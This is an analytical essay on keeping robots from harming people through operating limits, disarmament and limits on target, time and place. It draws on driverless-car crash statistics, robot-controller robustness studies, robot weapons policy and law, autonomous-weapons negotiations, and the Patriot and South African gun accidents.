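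The price is that the engineers have to predict the person instead. If somebody runs at 3 metres per second, the required gap grows from 1.3 to 2 metres, and a system that assumed walking pace will stop the arm too late. Layne makes a similar point about cobots. Other researchers have suggested designing robots whose motions people can predict, and he adds that the robots must also be able to predict people's movements, even in fast-changing situations. (The gap also does nothing about a part that flies out of the gripper.)

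### Where a driverless car may drive

A driverless car is limited to an operating domain, the stated conditions in which it may drive, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. This limits the situation much less than a factory cell does, because the car still shares the road with many strangers and cannot be fenced off or kept in an empty room.

A car has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. Location is easy to check, because the software can compare the car's position with a stored map and rule out any route that crosses the edge. Weather is harder, because the car has to estimate rainfall using sensors that work less well in heavy rain. The hardest conditions to detect are those that nobody thought to list, such as a carnival procession. The software might detect one only indirectly, for example when people keep moving in ways that it failed to predict. Once the car has detected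 the problem, it still needs time and space to stop somewhere safe, so the limit has to be set some way inside the conditions that the car can handle.

The best crash data come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were also in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes.

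A company's own safety statistics deserve some suspicion, but Waymo's are more trustworthy than most because it publishes the underlying data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the earlier of Waymo's two main peer-reviewed crash comparisons, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that the later one, which covered 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

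Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison across 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles. Compared with the newest human-driven vehicles, which have modern driver assistance, Waymo's cars had 86% and 90% fewer. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, though it used data from only about a million of Waymo's driverless miles.

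These comparisons all have limits. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and neither the benchmark nor Waymo's own figures include much driving in snow, because the cities get so little of it. The benchmark adjusts for where in a city the cars drive but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars would compare less well with sober, attentive ones. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

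Deaths are harder to assess than injuries, partly because they are rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. By the rule of three, a company would need about 224 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars did better than this. With one fatal crash, it would need about 354 million miles. Waymo's total is between the two, so it would be enough only if the record contained no fatal crashes, and Waymo's table does not list deaths separately from serious injuries. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city driving, as Waymo argues. Injuries are also easier to judge because, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains, a larger difference in performance takes fewer miles to establish.

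The crash data have a more basic weakness as evidence for premise 2: they compare two kinds of driver in the same setting, whereas the premise compares the same robot in two settings. A good driving system might do just as well in snow, and a bad one might crash often even on sunny streets in Phoenix. The data do show that people can measure a robot's failure rate within a fixed domain well enough to make useful forecasts. If Waymo's cars drive another 100 million miles in the same cities, we can reasonably expect around 67 injury crashes, but nobody could make a similar forecast for them in a Norwegian winter.

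### Moving the camera

Experiments on learned robot controllers come closer to testing premise 2, because researchers keep the controller the same and change its surroundings. Many of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate. The controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

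Many controllers succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that these tasks are almost identical to the ones the controllers trained on, so they tested three controllers with the objects moved. The success rates of OpenVLA and pi0 fell to zero once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. pi0.5 could handle shifts of up to roughly 0.4 units before it also failed.

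Some of the failures were strange. When the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing that the arm was supposed to pick up, the arm reached for the empty spot and grasped the air. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, it picked up the salad dressing anyway.

Anyone who knows that this arm has memorised a movement can predict what it will do, whatever is on the table, but a user who assumes that it is looking for the bottle will predict wrongly once somebody moves things. In the ICRC's terms, the arm is predictable in the narrow sense but unpredictable in the broad one. Keeping every object in its usual place makes it predictable in both.

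Fei and colleagues tested ten controllers against seven kinds of change and found that some reduced success far more than others. A controller called π0 succeeded in 94.2% of the standard tasks, but in only 15.8% when they moved the camera and 6.6% when they changed the arm's starting position. New textures for the table and walls usually lowered success rates less, by fewer than 5 percentage points for one controller. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but the largest ones doubled the camera's distance or swung it round by as much as 75 degrees.

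Newer controllers cope with some of these changes. Fei and colleagues retrained one controller on more than 20,000 varied examples, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), training on the same scenes from different viewpoints raised success with a moved camera from 16.8% to 87.2%, with no loss on the standard tasks. The controller in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded 96.2% of the time when the arm started in a different position, the change that had badly hurt π0's performance, but only 60.9% of the time when the camera moved.

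The collapse that researchers found in 2025 was partly a result of narrow training. A robot's owner can therefore make it more predictable by bolting the camera in place or by training the controller on many camera positions. Bolting the camera down is cheap and works today. Training on many positions is more useful if the robot has to work in many places, but somebody has to guess which changes to train for.

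It is hard to guess which conditions will make a robot fail, because controllers have different weaknesses. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven controllers under 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images, delayed commands and extra objects. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without the disturbances and from 40% to 63% with them. Motion blur left one controller with 69% of its normal success rate and another with 2%. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the instruction, even in the mildest form tested, cut two controllers' success rates to nearly zero, while the other five kept at least 60% of their normal performance. Engineers therefore can't simply reuse one controller's safe limits for another.

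These results support premise 2 quite strongly, but all the figures come from simulation, and a failed task doesn't necessarily injure anyone. An arm that reaches for the spot where a bottle used to be does no harm if the spot is empty, but it might hurt a child who is standing there.

More importantly, even in the standard setting, the robot is far from safe enough for some uses. *ΔWAM* reports 98.2% success on unaltered tasks, which is 18 failures in every 1,000, while the target in the hospital example is 1. Chen and colleagues ran 200 trials for each disturbance at each strength, so even a perfect score would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 1.5%. An owner who limits the setting knows what failure rate to expect but may still find it unacceptable.

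### When the boundary fails

Rare events can still happen in a limited setting. A child can run into a street that a driverless car has driven 10,000 times. Such events take a long time to turn up in ordinary tests, so some researchers look for them in simulated traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 test runs of the planning software from Autoware Universe, a driving system. The planner crashed about 4 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate, even though the testers gave it correct information about the traffic lights and everything around it. These tests can miss rare events that the simulated traffic doesn't allow, but a limited setting still leaves fewer ways for such events to happen.

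People are also likely to draw the boundary around the things that look dangerous to them, when the robot may be sensitive to something else. Few people would guess that a robot arm can cope with a new background but not with a new camera angle. The safest answer is to draw the boundary around the conditions engineers have tested and treat everything outside it as unknown, however harmless it looks. This will sometimes be over-cautious, and it can't help with conditions that nobody recorded during the tests, because nobody will notice when they change.

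The most serious problem is that owners have reasons to widen the boundary. A hospital that has paid for a delivery robot will want it to visit the wards as well as the service corridor, and this pressure made Wallach and Allen so pessimistic. But owners can widen the boundary without being reckless. Suppose the hospital in the corridor example adds a third kind of floor. The number of combinations rises from 16 to 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24, so the engineers need 8 × 3,000 = 24,000 more trials, which is half as many again as the original 16 combinations required and far fewer than they would need to test all 625.

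Waymo's record suggests that this sort of gradual expansion can work. In the cities where it operates, the rate of injury crashes for human drivers ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The rate for Waymo's cars ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, where they had driven just 8.6 million miles, it was 0.81. That is only about seven crashes, so the rate could easily change, but there is no sign that the cars became dangerous when they moved to a city where they had less experience. All five cities are warm and American, though, and driving in snow would be a much bigger step.

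Interactions between machines are harder to deal with. If two robots share a corridor and each can be in any of 16 situations, there are up to 16 × 16 = 256 joint situations to test, which would take 768,000 trials. A third robot raises the maximum to 4,096. Testing each robot alone reveals little about what happens when they meet in a doorway and each keeps making way for the other. The easiest solution is usually another limit, such as allowing only one robot in the corridor at a time. This is impossible on a public road, because nobody controls which other machines will turn up.

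### Whether "Extremely Low" was right

*6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans* gave a total limit on every robot and every choice a verdict of "Extremely Low", which has held up. Companies have kept developing robots, and a driverless car in San Francisco makes choices all day whose individual consequences nobody can predict.

The verdict is wrong when applied to graded limits. Fences, monitored distances and operating domains keep particular robots in situations they can mostly handle, and companies have adopted them because they are useful. A company can start selling rides in Phoenix years before its cars can drive everywhere. Commercial pressure, which was supposed to defeat the strategy, therefore also helps to sustain it, at least while the limited version makes money.

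Wallach and Allen came close to this view themselves, since they thought developers could take what worked best in limited contexts and combine it in more sophisticated machines. On this view, a robot's boundary is temporary and will keep moving outwards. That seems true of driverless cars. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than a third of its driverless miles in the previous six months.

Limits on where a robot may operate can still protect people when those limits change, if the robot is tested in each new setting and somebody outside the company can check its safety. US regulators require driverless car operators to report their crashes, so independent researchers can find out whether the cars are more dangerous in a new city. A shop that buys a second-hand warehouse robot and uses it around customers may have nobody checking whether it is safe there.

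## What changes when a robot is denied weapons

A robot that stays within its boundary can still do a lot of damage if it carries a gun. According to Premise 3, an unforeseen action does less harm if the robot has no weapon, and people have more time to stop it. Removing the gun doesn't change the robot's software or sensors, so it can make the robot more predictable only indirectly, by changing how people treat it.

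### Less damage

*6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans* reports that the South African cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007 killed nine soldiers and wounded 14. Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces over 26 years, or about 1.6 a year, so the cannon killed as many people in one malfunction as those accidents did in nearly six years. The comparison is crude, since Layne probably missed some deaths and the cannon was an unusually bad case. Still, a welding arm seems unlikely to hit 23 people before somebody cuts the power.

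Part of the difference between an armed and an unarmed robot is energy. A moving object's kinetic energy is ½ × mass × speed², so a 10-gram bullet at 800 metres per second has ½ × 0.01 × 800² = 3,200 joules. A 30-kilogram robot dog trotting at 1.6 metres per second has about 38. Kinetic energy is an imprecise measure of the injury an object can cause, but disarming the dog clearly removes most of its capacity to hurt a bystander. Disarming a car does not, because a 1,500-kilogram car at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) has 147,000 joules and can kill a pedestrian with or without a gun.

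A gun also endangers more people. A fixed arm with a reach of 1 metre can hit someone within an area of about 3 square metres, while a gun that is dangerous at 200 metres covers about 126,000 square metres of open ground. A factory can easily keep people out of the arm's reach, but a town can't clear the area around an armed robot every time it passes.

### More time

A bullet at 800 metres per second covers 200 metres in 0.25 seconds. The supervisor in the cart example needed 1 second to notice the danger, so the bullet would arrive before the supervisor noticed anything. The robot dog would take 125 seconds to trot the same distance.

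After the first shot, a supervisor can only prevent later ones. If a robot's gun fires 10 rounds a second and the supervisor needs 2.5 seconds to notice, decide and get a command through, the gun will have fired about 25 rounds before the command arrives.

Supervision therefore has to happen before the gun fires. The supervisor could watch the barrel. If it turns at 30 degrees per second, a 90-degree swing gives the supervisor 3 seconds, which is just enough, but a 60-degree swing gives only 2 seconds, which is too short. The supervisor also can't tell from a turning barrel whether the gun is about to fire. Keeping the gun locked until a person approves the shot is much safer, because a slow link then delays a shot instead of letting a mistaken one through. The person may still approve the wrong target.

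Guns are an extreme case, and some unarmed machines also leave people very little time to react. The car covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds. But a slow robot carrying a bomb may give people minutes to stop it before the bomb goes off.

### Whether an unarmed robot is more predictable

The simulated arm that reached for a missing bottle would have made the same mistake if it had carried a gun. If disarming a robot makes it more predictable, that is because people have more reason to interfere with an armed one. They may shoot at it, deceive its sensors or jam its communications link. Any of these can put the robot in a situation its engineers never tested, and jamming also cuts it off from its supervisor.

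A plan to put drones in American schools shows how this could go wrong. In mid-2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that a company called Campus Guardian Angel planned to run pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida that autumn. Its drones could distract a gunman, crash into him or shoot irritants at him. The EFF asked what would happen if the gunman fired at a small moving drone while people were fleeing behind it. A pupil might be shot even if the drone did exactly what its operator wanted.

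Disarming the drone wouldn't remove this danger, because a gunman might also fire at a camera drone that was showing the police where he was. An army has good reason to attack an unarmed robot that carries ammunition or finds targets. Unarmed machines can also be worth deceiving. Cornell University's *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns* (2017) reports a warning from Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, that an intruder might convince a self-driving car that it sees a motorway exit where none exists. The gain in predictability is therefore probably modest, and smaller on a battlefield than in a town. The case for this gain also rests on a guess about people's incentives, whereas the gains in severity and time follow from physics.

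### What counts as a weapon

A rule against arming robots could define a weapon in at least three ways:

- **Designed to injure.** A weapon is a device that somebody made for hurting people, such as a rifle.
- **Fitted to injure.** A weapon is anything that somebody has attached to the robot in order to hurt people, whatever its original purpose.
- **Able to injure.** A weapon is anything with which the robot could seriously hurt someone.

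These definitions give different answers for quite ordinary machines:

| Machine | Designed to injure | Fitted to injure | Able to injure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot with a shotgun for opening a van | Armed | Unarmed | Armed |
| Delivery drone with a kitchen knife taped on for an attack | Unarmed | Armed | Armed |
| Ordinary car | Unarmed | Unarmed | Armed |
| Humanoid with empty hands | Unarmed | Unarmed | Armed |

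In June 2015, Dallas police fired a shotgun from a robot to try to open the door of a van carrying explosives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* (2016). Nobody had attached the shotgun to hurt anyone, but a shotgun that goes off by mistake is just as dangerous whatever its intended use. To prevent accidents, then, it makes sense to ask what a device was designed for, but the reason somebody attached it matters more for preventing attacks, because an attacker can improvise a weapon.

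The criterion "able to injure" comes closest to the physical danger, but it is too broad to work as a ban. It would cover every car, most factory robots, and delivery drones, which can injure people by falling on them.

Humanoid robots are the hardest to deny weapons. In the same lecture, Weld said that "Brains don't kill". He placed the danger in a machine's effectors, the devices or systems it can operate, and suggested that the most dangerous might be a humanlike hand, since a hand could ultimately build anything else. The danger also depends on how well the controller can use the hand, and many controllers still struggle when someone moves the camera. But a humanoid with a capable controller can arm itself by picking something up. Keeping it unarmed means controlling what is in the room, so a ban on weapons also limits the settings where it can operate.

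A rule can cover how people use a robot as well as what it carries. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model a New York City bill of March 2021 that would have stopped police from using armed robots, or using any robot in a way that was substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Covering both seems the best approach. A ban on weapons can cover devices that somebody designed or fitted to injure people, and a ban on dangerous uses can deal with cars and hands, for example by making it illegal to send a car into a crowd without making it illegal to own one.

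### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot at police officers during a protest in Dallas, killing five and wounding seven. Police cornered him in a building, and negotiations failed during an hours-long standoff. The police chief then told his officers to find a way to stop Johnson without putting more of them in danger. In *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a briefing for Congress, James (2016) reports that they used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to place about a pound of C-4 explosive behind a wall next to Johnson, then set it off, killing him.

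The Dallas robot had a camera and an arm that could lift at least 60 pounds. A criminologist told reporters in 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016) that such an arm is essentially an extension handle, which police can use to carry a bomb, a camera, a phone or food. GBH (2016) reported that police in San Jose used a similar robot in 2015 to deliver a phone and a pizza. Police armed the Dallas robot by putting a different object in its claw, without needing an engineer to convert it.

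The Dallas case offers little evidence about premise 3, because officers steered the robot and the explosion did what they intended. The dispute was about whether distance makes killing too easy. One expert whom James quotes argued that force becomes easier to use the further officers are from it, while another saw no fundamental ethical difference between the robot and a sniper's rifle.

The rifle comparison is persuasive if the police have already decided, with good reason, to kill someone. It doesn't show whether having the robot affects that decision. As Governing points out, police may use force to protect themselves, but a robot has no life to protect. When no officer is in the line of fire, the police can often wait, which is a reason to send a robot with a phone. Dallas police said they had run out of such options.

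James reports that the Pentagon transferred 479 bomb-disposal robots to police forces between 2006 and 2014. Many departments could therefore have copied Dallas, but few seem to have wanted to. The Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (December 2022) reported that American police had rarely used robots to confront or kill suspects.

### Promises by manufacturers

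In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to help others do so. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they argued that arming robots that are widely available and can reach places where people live and work would create new risks. Boston Dynamics' chief executive was also worried about makeshift weapons and public trust, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

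The companies said they would review what customers planned to do with the robots and look into technical features that might prevent weaponization, according to TweakTown's *Boston Dynamics, other companies say robots should not be weaponized*. ZME Science noted that the companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, and that they had not worked out exactly how to stop customers from arming the robots.

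ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the company's copy of the pledge letter, was still online in July 2026. But the pledge is voluntary and binds only the companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to the US military and doesn't tell government customers how to use them, did not sign it. Two months after the pledge, Michigan Tech (2022) noted that a Chinese company had produced a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be dropped into place by a drone.

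A company can also change its mind. Skydio, a major supplier of drones to American police, did not sign the letter, but many people believed it would stop the military from arming its drones. In mid-2026, the EFF reported, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to give that impression and called such bans "ultimately misguided". Bry was talking about the military, but the EFF worries that keeping weapons off police drones now depends on the same sort of company policy, because lawmakers have done so little.

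### Bans on police and civilians

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots for potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances, but the city prohibited this within a week. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police chief called using robots this way "a last resort option". The police didn't plan to give robots guns, but they wanted to be able to attach explosives.

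After protests, the board banned lethal use on 6 December and sent the question back to a committee. The Associated Press calls the vote unanimous. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* says five supervisors switched sides and the ban passed 8–3. Both may be right, because the unanimous vote was on the wider equipment policy that contained the ban. Police could still use robots to inspect dangerous scenes and remove bombs.

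The ban was only "for now", but the EFF was still citing it in 2026, mainly to complain that it was too narrow. The EFF wants any such policy to cover drones as well as robots, and to rule out pepper spray, rubber bullets and tasers as well as deadly force. Less-lethal weapons matter because police can turn to them instead, as Oakland's did when they gave up a plan for robots with shotguns and chose pepper spray.

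Several states have considered going further. California's legislature unanimously passed a bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it would have restricted potentially beneficial police uses, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports that New York's proposal would restrict civilians, Montana's would also cover local police, and Rhode Island's would stop police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, armed or not.

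Massachusetts has come closest to a general ban. The Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon". It defines a weapon as a device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure a person, and lists explosives and chemical irritants as examples. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody. The bill covers both remotely operated and autonomous robots. It would also forbid anyone, including police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person, as a robot with hands could.

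Large exceptions would let the Pentagon, the state's National Guard and defence companies working under Pentagon contracts go on arming robots. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Athol Daily News (2026) made the police exceptions sound broader by describing them as bomb disposal and "imminent threats", but the text doesn't allow police to use an armed robot against the person making the threat. Under these rules, Dallas's shotgun would probably have been legal in 2015, but the C-4 charge it used in 2016 probably would not.

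The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. It was referred to a Senate committee the next day, and LegiScan's *Relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) still listed that referral as the last action at the end of August. The legislature has loosened its 31 July deadline for bills in conference committee (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*), but a bill normally reaches conference only after both chambers have passed a version. An earlier version of the bill died in committee at the end of 2024. On 30 November 2026, Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans had no laws protecting them from armed police robots and drones. San Francisco's ban is at least a partial exception.

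Robot makers have mostly supported the Massachusetts bill. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reported that Boston Dynamics and two industry groups testified for it in July 2025. A company that sells robots to warehouses gains little from armed ones and could lose customers if somebody uses its product in a shooting. Robot makers therefore have a commercial reason to support this restriction, as they do for operating domains, at least if they don't have much military business.

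### Bolting on a gun

One objection to denying robots weapons is that a robot built to carry cargo can also carry a gun. Armies convert robots this way, as Ukraine's has with ground vehicles, and civilians have tried something similar with drones. During the Massachusetts debate, a legislator cited a Tennessee man who was preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb in 2024, and an Arizona teenager who had planned to set off an explosive on a drone at a pride parade.

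Somebody could still fit a gun to an unarmed warehouse robot. This is a much stronger objection to disarmament as a defence against attacks than as a defence against accidents, because the robot can't shoot anyone by mistake until it has a gun. Fitting one also takes some skill, since the gun needs a mount that can handle the recoil and some way to aim and fire.

A contract lets a manufacturer refuse suspicious customers, and cut off repairs and updates if a buyer arms the robot. It is much less useful against a thief or someone who buys the robot second-hand, and it does nothing if the manufacturer is willing to sell armed robots.

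Software locks can go further, because they stay with the robot when it changes hands. A manufacturer could disable a stolen robot remotely or program it not to work with unrecognised attachments. But a gun with its own battery, camera and radio trigger doesn't need to connect to the robot's software, so the robot may carry it like any other 5-kilogram load. A determined owner could also replace the software or keep the robot offline. The Massachusetts bill allows waivers for companies developing ways to detect or prevent unauthorised weaponization, which is sensible, since they will need to test those methods on armed robots.

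A law can apply to people whom contracts and locks don't stop, including second-hand buyers and companies that sell robots with weapons already attached. It probably won't deter someone already willing to commit murder, and the Tennessee and Arizona cases suggest that existing laws can deal with some plots. A ban is most useful when there is no evidence of a plot. If somebody bolts a legally owned rifle to a legally owned robot, police in a state with a ban could act without proving what the owner meant to do with it.

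These efforts to keep weapons off robots do not restrain armies. The Massachusetts bill exempts the military, the manufacturers' pledge allows existing government technologies, and international talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons rather than armed robots in general. For armies, the practical question is which targets an armed machine may attack, where, and for how long.

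## Armed machines limited by target, time and place

Diplomats in Geneva have worked for more than a decade on a version of Wallach and Allen's fallback, restricting where and how people use robot weapons. They mostly assume that armies will have autonomous weapons, and argue about what such a weapon may attack without further orders, and how far and how long it may search for a target.

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 contains the clearest list of limits. It is a draft from the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Under the draft, states should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters and make sure it can shut down. States changed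 the draft a good deal before they adopted anything, but it is a useful guide to what each limit is for.

### What each limit does

A limit on target type specifies what kind of object the weapon will attack. No sensor detects "the enemy", so engineers must choose a signal to stand in for it, such as a radar's pulses or the outline of a tank. This works well if civilians own nothing that produces the same signal. That is mostly true of air defence radars but not of pickup trucks, since many civilians own trucks that look much like an armed group's from above.

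The December draft would have confined autonomous weapons to "military objects". ICRC (2026) recommends a narrower category, military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a farmhouse can become a military objective when soldiers fire from it and stop being one when they leave. A weapon allowed to attack farmhouses therefore has to track what the people inside are doing, which is much harder than recognising a tank.

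Time matters because the commander's information goes out of date. Suppose something important changes in the target area at random times, on average once every 50 hours, such as a family moving back into a house. The chance that nothing has changed after t hours is e^(−t/50). A weapon that operates for 2 hours has about a 4% chance of meeting at least one change, and a weapon that operates for 24 hours has about a 38% chance. The commander can also guess more easily what might change during a shorter mission.

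Someone can check a small area beforehand. An officer with a recent aerial photograph can check every building in one square kilometre, but probably not in a thousand. The boundary's position matters as well as the area's size. In the Iranian city of Minab, a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Bloomberg did not link the strike to an autonomous weapon, but a planner drawing a circle around such a base could easily include the school.

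Capping the number of engagements limits how many wrong attacks a weapon can make, though it doesn't help the weapon choose targets correctly. If a person has to renew the weapon's permission after every two attacks, a fault that makes it detect tanks everywhere will cause two wrong attacks instead of 40. A drone that blows itself up on its target can attack only once, but a commander can get around that limit by launching 40 drones.

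The limit on self-modification protects all the others, since a boundary is of little use if the weapon can change it. The draft expressly covered "real-time machine learning", which can quickly make a weapon's earlier trials out of date. But the draft covered only significant changes, without defining "significant". Moving the search area by 100 metres may be trivial in a desert, but in a town it may put a school inside the area.

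Deactivation lets people act on what they learn after launch. A commander who hears of a ceasefire can call off an attack if the command arrives in time and nobody has jammed the link. The draft didn't require this, because it allowed states to make the weapon possible to deactivate in time "and/or" give it a mechanism for destroying or disabling itself. A weapon that shut itself down after an hour would therefore comply, even if nobody could stop it during that hour.

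### Counting the vehicles

Suppose a drone hunts for tanks in a region where civilian vehicles turn up at a constant rate of 2 per square kilometre per hour, and it examines each vehicle once. If it covers A square kilometres for T hours,

civilian vehicles exposed = 2 × A × T.

At a rate of 2 vehicles per square kilometre per hour, a drone that covers 4 square kilometres for half an hour exposes 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 vehicles. A drone that covers 100 square kilometres for 24 hours exposes 2 × 100 × 24 = 4,800. The area is 25 times as large and the mission 48 times as long, so the exposure is 1,200 times as great.

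If the drone mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, the short mission causes an average of 0.004 wrong attacks, or one in every 250 missions. The long mission causes an average of 4.8, and the chance that it causes none is 0.999^4,800, or less than 1%.

The factor of 1,200 doesn't depend on the error rate, which is the main advantage of limiting time and area. Nobody knows how often a drone will mistake a van for a tank in next year's war, amid smoke and enemy deception, but the short mission exposes far fewer vehicles to that mistake whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. Speed-and-separation monitoring has the same advantage, since it protects people from a robot arm without anyone having to predict where the arm will go.

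The example leaves out vehicles already in the area when the mission starts. If there were 5 per square kilometre, the short mission would expose another 20, for a total of 24, and the long mission would expose a total of 5,300. The ratio would drop from 1,200 to about 220. Shortening the mission further can't bring the total below 20, so only a smaller area, or a person checking first, would help those vehicles.

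Vehicles also tend to drive in across the edge of an area instead of appearing evenly inside it. Doubling the sides of a square quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so perhaps only twice as many vehicles enter. But each one takes about twice as long to cross, which gives a drone that keeps checking twice as many chances to misidentify it. Total vehicle-hours therefore still grow with area multiplied by time.

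A more serious problem is that mistakes may come in clusters. The drone might identify everything correctly except one model of bakery van, which it always mistakes for a tank. If 1 vehicle in 1,000 is one of these vans, the average number of wrong attacks stays the same, but if the bakery sends out its whole fleet one morning, the drone may attack ten vans in a row. A cap on engagements helps most in this case, because a person has to check the first one or two results before the drone can continue.

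With tight limits, the drone also finds fewer tanks. If the long mission would meet 10 tanks, spread evenly over the area and the day, a short mission at a random time and place would almost never meet one. The proportion of wrong attacks would stay the same, because the short mission would cut right and wrong attacks by the same factor. On either mission, a drone that recognised every tank would make 4.8 wrong attacks for every 10 right ones, so about a third of its attacks would hit civilians.

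The proportion of wrong attacks falls only if the commander knows where the tanks will be. If scouts report that all 10 will take one road in the next half-hour, the machine encounters 10 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles on the short mission, and only about 1 attack in 2,500 is wrong. Tight limits are therefore a real handicap for an army without good intelligence but only a minor one for an army with it.

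### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air defence system, was operating under several limits when it killed three friendly airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Patriot battery that hit the Tornado was limited by target type. Its crew could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as one. The limit therefore depended on the computer's criteria for such missiles, which a British board of inquiry found too broad because they described anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed.

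Another safeguard failed at the same time. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, but the crew got no answer from the Tornado, and the board thought the aircraft's equipment had probably broken down. The crew had about a minute to decide, which is ample by the timing rule for supervisors, and a person made the decision to fire. But the crew had little information apart from what was on the screen. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system.

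In the second shootdown, a form of deactivation failed. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units were by then keeping their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently expecting a further decision before anyone fired. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired immediately.

The limits on time and place would have been hard to tighten, because a Patriot battery has to stay on for as long as missiles might arrive, and it guards a place that friendly aircraft may fly past all day. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that the war involved about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition sorties. If every sortie had passed every unit, there would have been 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two shootdowns would be an error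 rate of less than 1 in a million. That rate is excellent by most standards, but with so many chances for error, there were still two shootdowns, which killed three people.

The December draft's restriction to military objects would have made no difference, because a friendly jet is a military object. Most limits that diplomats discuss aim to protect civilians. An army that wants to protect its own pilots needs additional limits, such as corridors where its air defences may not fire.

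### The South African gun

The gun that killed nine South African soldiers in October 2007 was also limited by time and place. The army was using it in a planned live-fire exercise on a training ground, with no enemies or town in front of the guns. The gun, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft model that can aim by computer, swung round and fired along the line of neighbouring guns.

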